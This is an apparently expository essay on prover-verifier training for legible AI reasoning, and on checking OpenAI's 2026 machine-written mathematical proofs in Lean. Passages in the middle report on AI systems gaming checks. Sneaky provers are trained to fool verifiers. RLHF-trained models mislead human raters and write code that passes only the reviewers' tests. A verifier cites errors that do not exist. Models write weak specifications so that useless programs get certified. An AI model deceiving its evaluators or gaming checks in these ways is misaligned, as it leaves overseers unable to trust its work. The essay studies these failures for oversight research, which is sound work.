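The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. The prover became weak and wrote rambling nonsense when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of its size. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out that different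 training settings would have helped.

### A correct solution that fails the test

Kim and Lee call a prover checkable if some verifier meets two conditions:

- Whenever the prover's answer is correct, the verifier accepts its solution.
- The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever writes it.

The first condition rules out false rejections of this prover's solutions, and the second rules out all false acceptances. Kirchner and colleagues also required the prover's answers to always be correct. Kim and Lee drop this requirement because a model can get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the rest.

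Suppose a verifier can check a multiplication and compare a single sentence with the question, but cannot work out which multiplications a problem calls for. A prover correctly answers the question about Shawna's father with "3 × 3 = 9; 9 × 5 = 45". The verifier cannot tell this from a wrong solution such as "3 × 5 = 15; 15 × 5 = 75", so it either accepts both, which breaks the second condition, or rejects both, which breaks the first.

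The prover can fix this by writing, "Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, so she is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 9 × 5 = 45." The verifier can now require every multiplication to follow from a sentence that matches the question. To reach 75, a sneaky prover would have to write that Shawna is five times as old as Aliya, which contradicts the question, or follow "three times" with 3 × 5, and the verifier can catch either error.

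The definition depends on the verifier being limited in this way, because a verifier that already knew every answer would meet both conditions even if the prover wrote only "45". Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee, each prove that ideal play in their games leads to a checkable prover, but their proofs place no limit on the verifier's ability, so they do not show that the solutions will be readable. In the experiments, any pressure to write readably comes from using a weak verifier.

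### Separating the answer from the write-up

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer by whatever means worked best and a second to make its working readable. Kim and Lee tried this in a "decoupled prover-verifier game". They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A faithful translator received the problem and the solver's working, and had to write a convincing solution with the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator also received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one. The verifier trained on the work of both translators over eight rounds.

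The solver and translators started from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the verifier was even smaller. Kim and Lee tested accuracy on 1,024 school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy has almost vanished, but the design nearly guarantees this. The translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. It would be just as accurate if it wrote nonsense and then copied the answer.

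The comparison with ordinary training also probably makes the new method look better than it is. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game kept only about 27 per cent of the solver's gain in accuracy, whereas the original kept half. Their prover had to write its final solution without working on the problem first, which they acknowledge may have been another main cause of the loss.

The translator therefore needs to make solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test whether it does so for people, but they observe that the write-ups became shorter and more structured, and they print some examples. One problem asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. The translator's first version is wordy, but it includes the sum 42 + 126 = 168. The version from round 8 calculates the 126 books lent on the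 second day, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round takes the same two steps and answers 126. In this example, the shorter solution is harder to check than the wordy one, because a checker has to do the last step herself to tell which answer is right.

### Does the write-up reflect how the model found the answer?

Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They also instruct it to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not depend on this. The translator may therefore replace the solver's argument with a different one.

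This does little harm in mathematics. If the solver reaches 168 through two mistakes that cancel out, and the translator supplies a valid derivation, the reader is right to accept the answer. Mathematicians do not usually publish their failed attempts either. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which describes how the model reasoned.

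The difference matters more when a reader wants to know why a system made a decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and a translator justifies the refusal by citing her low income. Every sentence in the justification may be true, and the refusal may even be reasonable, but the justification would mislead an inspector looking for discrimination.

Kirchner and colleagues worry that rewarding a model for how its working looks could teach it to hide its intentions there. Separating the two models helps here, because Kim and Lee's solver gets no such reward and an inspector can read its original working alongside the write-up. However, that working may be as hard to read as the solutions Kirchner and colleagues got when they trained only for correctness.

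### Clarity or persuasion?

A prover rewarded for convincing a verifier might learn to persuade it without writing more clearly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that this happens in ordinary training on human feedback, where a model learns from automated ratings that imitate people's. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after this training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

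On the reading questions, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after it. On programs, the rate rose by 18 percentage points. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy at either task. On the reading questions, the models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. Human reviewers of programs typically wrote two or three simple tests, and the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed others, and its code became less readable.

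Prover-verifier training has two safeguards that the training described above lacked. The helpful prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier only when its answer is correct, and the sneaky prover keeps looking for ways to make wrong answers convincing. The verifier is then trained on the solutions that fooled it, so each trick soon stops working. Kirchner and colleagues measured how long a newly trained sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier, which generally increased with each round. They also tried using a single prover and rewarding it for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. Retraining still made the verifier harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

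The safeguards protect the verifier better than they protect people, because a trick that works on people but not on the small model never enters the training data as a success. The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge as training went on, so the method also produces a model skilled at deception. That finding and the one about the single prover come from a pilot study with only ten checkers, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

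When Kirchner and colleagues used a different reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such distinct styles that a very small model could easily tell them apart. The researchers think that a verifier trained on such solutions learns to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. It would then reject a correct solution written in the sneaky style and could accept a wrong one in the helpful style.

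The decoupled game adds another problem, because the faithful translator must defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which it was 43 per cent of the time on the test problems. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both translators then try to trick the verifier. They changed the reward for these cases in training, but this removed only part of the incentive to do so. The translator loses at most about 1.7 points for a write-up of a wrong answer that scores above average, and 2 points for one that scores below average. It would be safer to let the translator report that it cannot find a good argument for the solver's answer.

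### Harder mathematics and other subjects

Kirchner and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, trained only on school mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a much more capable model to write proofs for competition problems, using a second trained model as the verifier. The verifier learned to predict the marks that experts gave to proofs, but it could earn full reward by predicting the right mark and citing errors that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a third model to check whether the errors were real. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as rated by the third model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks remained as accurate as before.

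The final system, using a long search for each proof, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This suggests that training against a learned verifier can work for difficult proofs. But the training included no sneaky prover. The verifier was also not weaker than the prover, and in the final tests one model both wrote and checked the proofs, so the results do not show that a weaker judge could follow them.

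A checker as strong as the prover can also miss errors. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that when the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate sessions, it often missed subtle flaws. This resembles the failure of the equal-sized verifier in the school mathematics experiment, although here nobody had trained the models against each other.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared the reasoning of 12 openly available models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. They gave two small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to help the small models less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 per cent, but ranked eleventh for helpfulness.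 However, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and was among the four most accurate models, so a model can be both accurate and helpful.

In mathematics, small checkers were also much better at spotting wrong solutions when they came from models whose working was more helpful. In logic, the checkers raised fewer false alarms about these models' solutions but did not find more errors. In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the working. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can redo a calculation but cannot work out a scientific fact it does not know. If so, clearer writing would do little to help a judge who lacks the facts. The researchers did not train any model to be more legible or test human readers, so this is only indirect evidence about prover-verifier games.

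For computer programs, researchers can use a formal verifier, which checks mathematically that a program meets a written specification. But if the model also writes the specification, it can make the task easier by writing a weak one. Suppose a program should sort a list of names alphabetically, but the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the verifier correctly certifies it even though the program is useless. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes this problem and adds a separate audit that can overrule the verifier.

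## OpenAI's machine-written proofs of 2026

A proof assistant can also certify something other than what people wanted. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI released several batches of mathematics written by its models, much of it with formal proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

| Date | What OpenAI released | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | A counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Nine mathematicians published their own version the same day |
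| 1 August | Ten results, each with a Lean proof | No confirmed error in the main results by September, but one chapter not fully checked |
| 8 September | A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, with a Lean proof | Independent review unfinished in late September |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results |

### A counterexample that mathematicians rewrote

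In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, most points have four others at distance 1. If the grid shrinks until the old distance 5 becomes 1, most points have twelve, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². With grids of this kind Erdős obtained

n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs for some positive constant c. The exponent falls back towards 1 as n grows, and most mathematicians expected that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

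Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and seven other mathematicians responded on the day of the announcement with *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which contains what they call a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the proof. They simplified the argument, made it somewhat more general, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. They started from a version of the model's text that people had already improved using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

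Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon built on the result by working out an explicit bound. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion about how large the exponent can be, which began the day after the announcement. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean proof of 14,831 lines and another, by a separate system, of about 33,000. Both proofs assume two older theorems without proving them, and the researchers behind the shorter proof compared the formal statements of these theorems with the original sources by hand. But the mathematicians who accepted the counterexample in May did so because they had worked through the argument, not because of a Lean proof.

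### Do the steps follow, and does the statement say the right thing?

As with Flyspeck, the kernel checks the steps of a Lean proof, but someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how an AI system could produce a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians who state it this way take the natural numbers to start at 1. If the system starts the natural numbers at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution.

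No program can check whether a formal statement means the same as the conjecture it is supposed to express. Kallel and El Louadi explain why, adapting an argument that James Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988. Suppose mathematicians have expressed a conjecture Q in ordinary language, and S is the formal statement to be checked against it. A program can compare only formal texts, so somebody must first translate Q into another formal statement, S′. The program may then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but this helps only if S′ means the same as Q, and checking that with a further translation would raise the same question again.

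Further formal work can still make the comparison easier. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that many people have read and used. If S′ relies on those definitions, a proof that S and S′ are equivalent lets the reader compare the conjecture with S′ instead of S. People can also test a definition on known cases. For example, if a definition of "prime number" wrongly includes 1, checking in Lean whether 1 is prime will expose the mistake. But a definition that passes these tests can still be wrong in a case nobody tested.

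Kallel and El Louadi's argument shows that the chain of translations must end in an informal judgment, but not, as they conclude, that a human must make it. A language model can also read a conjecture and a Lean statement and judge whether they match. Whether to trust its judgment depends on how reliable the model is, and there is reason for caution when the company that made it also made the model that wrote the proof.

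### What the August files contain

OpenAI's August release covered ten problems in fields from geometry to quantum information. Kallel and El Louadi downloaded its files on 28 August and found 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements. A reader who trusts Lean to check the proofs therefore needs to read only the statements, about 0.26 per cent of the material. OpenAI had made this easier by putting the statements in twelve separate files. The proofs had no missing steps and used only three standard axioms, and OpenAI had set them up to be rechecked with a second, independent kernel.

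The statements are short, but few people can judge them. The twelve files define 218 terms of their own to state 38 theorems, although each file also imports all of mathlib. The file on the closest vector problem, which is about finding the nearest point in a lattice, has 40 such definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The files on Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups have only three each. A reader has to compare each definition with the term's standard meaning. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer.

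Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes. The file on Connes's conjecture defines property (T), a property of groups, by testing a group only against spaces in the group's own universe. The usual definition has no such limit. For countable groups the difference is probably harmless, because fairly small spaces are enough for the test, but a reader checking the definition has to know this, and Lean's kernel does not check it.

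The release's metadata lists the files as "agent-reviewed", so the recorded reviewer was a model. Kallel and El Louadi first take this to mean that no human expert had checked the statements. They later concede, correctly, that someone at OpenAI may have read them. They also admit that counting bytes and definitions is a crude measure of how hard a text is to read.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

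A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Every group has an associated algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups sometimes have the same algebra, as the whole numbers under addition and the pairs of whole numbers do. Alain Connes conjectured that two different groups cannot have the same algebra if they have property (T) and satisfy the "infinite conjugacy class" condition, which roughly means that every element except the identity has infinitely many variants within the group. OpenAI's model produced a claimed counterexample.

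Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in the counterexample did not satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-written, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right. About four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi called the dispute unresolved. One is a management consultant and the other works at a business school, and they take no position on the mathematics.

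They do, however, classify the dispute as one that an expert has to judge. The open question was whether lemmas argued for one type of group apply to the groups that the proof uses. According to them, the Lean statement includes the infinite conjugacy class condition and defines it in the standard way. Their classification seems mistaken, because the kernel would reject any step that used a lemma that did not apply. So unless the kernel is faulty, the groups satisfy the condition as the file defines it, and a critic who accepts that definition has to accept that they do. The critic could still object to the written manuscript or to another definition in the file.

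The kernel's check had therefore probably resolved the critique already, but few readers could see this. The statement is only 223 lines long, but judging it takes someone who knows von Neumann algebras, reads Lean fluently, and is willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that such a person had judged it publicly.

They expect this shortage to get worse because proofs are becoming cheap to produce but still take experts a long time to check. OpenAI reported that running the model cost under $2,000 per problem, although it did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. If every attempt succeeded, a million dollars would pay for 500 proofs. If each statement takes a week to check, a field with five suitable readers, each with two weeks a year to spare, could check ten statements a year.

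Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different fates of the May and August releases to the people who rewrote the May proof. That is plausible, but they compare only two releases, and the August release contained ten results. They also argue that a mathematician who reads a proof line by line also notices whether its statement makes sense. When a kernel checks the proof instead, somebody has to check the statement separately.

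### What the September audit found

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reached a more favourable view on 10 September in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. They studied 18 reviewer reports, one to three on each chapter of OpenAI's manuscript, as the collection stood on 27 August, but did not recheck the ten proofs from scratch. They found no confirmed mathematical error in any main result.

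The audit deserves some caution. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the reviewing project and wrote part of the material they assessed, and they say that they are not independent of it. An AI system helped them write and check the audit. The 18 reports may not come from 18 independent reviewers, and many cover only part of a chapter. The chapter on Connes's conjecture had only one report, whose reviewer judged the main construction sound.

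One objection turned out to be a reading error. Chapter 6 concerns players who try to win many rounds of a game at once. An early report, to which Sienicki and Sienicki had contributed, said that a condition in one of the chapter's lemmas appeared to be reversed. The lemma requires the average chance of *losing* a remaining round, given that the players have won certain others, to be above a threshold δ. The manuscript marks losing by a bar over the symbol for winning, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. If the chance of losing is 5 per cent and δ is 10 per cent, the true condition fails, but without the bar it appears to hold, because the chance of winning is 95 per cent. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the reviewers withdrew it because that formula was not in the manuscript.

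Chapter 8 remains in doubt. It contains a claimed proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives a maximum volume for a convex body whose centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several steps involving limits were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki call the verification incomplete, which seems right, since the second reviewer had too little detail to confirm that the argument worked.

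### When a conclusion has support from elsewhere

The audit also reports a separate disproof of Connes's conjecture. S. Zhou, working at the same time as OpenAI and with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed two different groups that meet Connes's conditions and have the same algebra, which is enough to refute the conjecture. A mathematician who accepts Zhou's proof can therefore reject the conjecture without judging OpenAI's argument.

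Zhou's result does not show that OpenAI's proof is correct, though. OpenAI claims an infinite family of different groups that share an algebra, whereas Zhou provides only a pair. If OpenAI's proof had a flaw, Zhou's pair would still disprove the conjecture, but the claim about the infinite family would be unproven.

The hardness result for the closest vector problem has better outside support. OpenAI's theorem says that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find a lattice point within n^(1/400) times the smallest possible distance, where n is the dimension. Z. Song has since claimed the same for a factor of almost n^(1/8). When n is 1,000, these factors are about 1.02 and 2.4. Any method that always came within 1.02 times the smallest distance would also come within 2.4 times it, so if Song is right and both use the same definitions, OpenAI's conclusion follows, but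 this would not confirm OpenAI's proof.

Other mathematicians have used the mechanism of OpenAI's proof for the non-sofic groups in Chapter 3 to construct new examples. They did not check the proof sentence by sentence, but they had to engage with how the argument works, and they might well have noticed a serious flaw if there was one.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 8 September that about ten thousand AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The written version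 has 166 pages.

The problem is one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its official description has several versions, and OpenAI's result covers those with an outside force but not the unforced ones that most people have in mind. The institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that it would evaluate the work without hurry. In late September, independent reviewers had not finished checking the written proof or comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim. Two follow-up papers assumed the construction was correct.

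Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued on 6 October, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes one of their examples, in which an estimate in the written proof requires four additional derivatives but the Lean result cited for it uses five. An estimate that needs more derivatives is normally weaker, so Lean has presumably not checked the version in the written proof.

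If Lean has checked a proof of the right final statement, the theorem is true even if the written proof contains a mistake, because the Lean proof is a complete argument by itself. But Lean's check does not guarantee that the 166 written pages are correct, which matters to someone studying them to learn how a singularity forms.

Bastounis and colleagues also use a theorem about what computers can decide to argue that faithful automatic translation into a formal language is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but a particular translation may still be correct, and people may still be able to check it.

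On 6 October OpenAI also published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts by the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Aryal reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. For the rest, readers have only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors.

### Why the proofs are hard to read

Referees often rely on signs that an argument may be wrong before they find a mistake. Klowden and Tao call these signs the "smell" of a proof. They worry that AI systems trained only for formal correctness will write "odorless" proofs, which look like good human ones but do not show why the argument works or which parts matter most.

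Tao (2026) adds in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a proof can be "too slickly written". Human authors tend to leave traces where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and these show the reader where to slow down. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial points, pass quickly over the new idea, and fail to relate the result to earlier work. Suppose one of a proof's 400 steps is wrong and a referee has time to check 20. She can start with the steps where the author visibly struggled, but if every step reads equally smoothly, she may have to choose at random, which gives her only a 5 per cent chance of checking the faulty step. Authors also make mistakes in steps they found easy, so visible struggle is only a rough guide.

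A November study, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests another difficulty. The researchers had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and compared their citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. In the proofs by Claude Opus 4.6, about 40 per cent of citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13 per cent in Heath. For one proposition about proportions, Heath cites three earlier theorems, while the model argues from the definition of proportion. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference. The models' average proof lengths ranged from 375 to 702 words, compared with 314 for Heath's.

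Part of the gap may arise because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves obvious postulates and definitions unmentioned. But the models also cited theorems from further back, which the listing requirement does not explain so easily. The researchers did not test whether people found the proofs harder to follow, and results about Euclid may not apply to modern research.

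In an October study of formal proofs, Aryal compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's October library and compared them with mathlib, which people wrote and reviewed. He measured how much repetition the proofs avoid. If the same 50-step calculation occurs three times in a proof, stating it once as an intermediate claim and citing it where needed saves almost 100 steps. In OpenAI's proofs, intermediate claims saved 31 per cent of the steps that could be saved this way, compared with 73 per cent in mathlib. Some of the repetition comes from automated tools whose output no author can tidy. Among proofs that did not call such tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. OpenAI's proofs also contain many intermediate claims that save nothing, and 40 per cent of the proofs would be shorter with no intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib.

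The contrast is smaller than it looks. Aryal's averages imply that naming every worthwhile repetition would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 8 per cent, and the existing claims can account for about 2 of those 8 percentage points. In mathlib the figures are about 3 and 2. Mathlib is also unusually tidy, because reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them. Two human research efforts, closer in purpose to OpenAI's, achieved 61 per cent of the available savings. Poor use of intermediate claims is therefore probably not the main reason people struggle with these proofs, especially since most readers will read the written version and not the Lean code.

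### Is a machine check enough?

Some people would say that nobody needs to read the proofs. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) presents this view in order to answer it. If AI systems find the theorems and proof assistants check every step, there seems to be little reason to keep paying mathematicians to study them. The case is stronger than Park allows. Human reviewers miss errors, as they did in the printed proof of the Kepler conjecture, and they can find errors that are not there, as with the missing bar. Tao himself notes that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

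Park accepts that such a proof can give every reason to believe its conclusion, but like Deligne he also wants to understand it. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 shows that they total 5,050. Writing the list forwards and then backwards underneath shows why, because it makes a hundred pairs that each add up to 101, and the sum of the list is half the total. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal signed an open letter that likewise treated solving problems as a means to understanding. Wanting to understand is a good reason to study a proof after it has been accepted, but not a reason to doubt the theorem.

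Park's other objection, that the certified theorem may differ slightly from the intended one, does bear on whether to accept the result. But a reader can check this by reading the statement and its definitions, and leave the proof to the kernel. For the Navier–Stokes result, a specialist would have to compare the final Lean statement with the Clay Institute's wording. She could do this without reading the 166 pages, and a mismatch between those pages and the Lean proof would not affect her answer.
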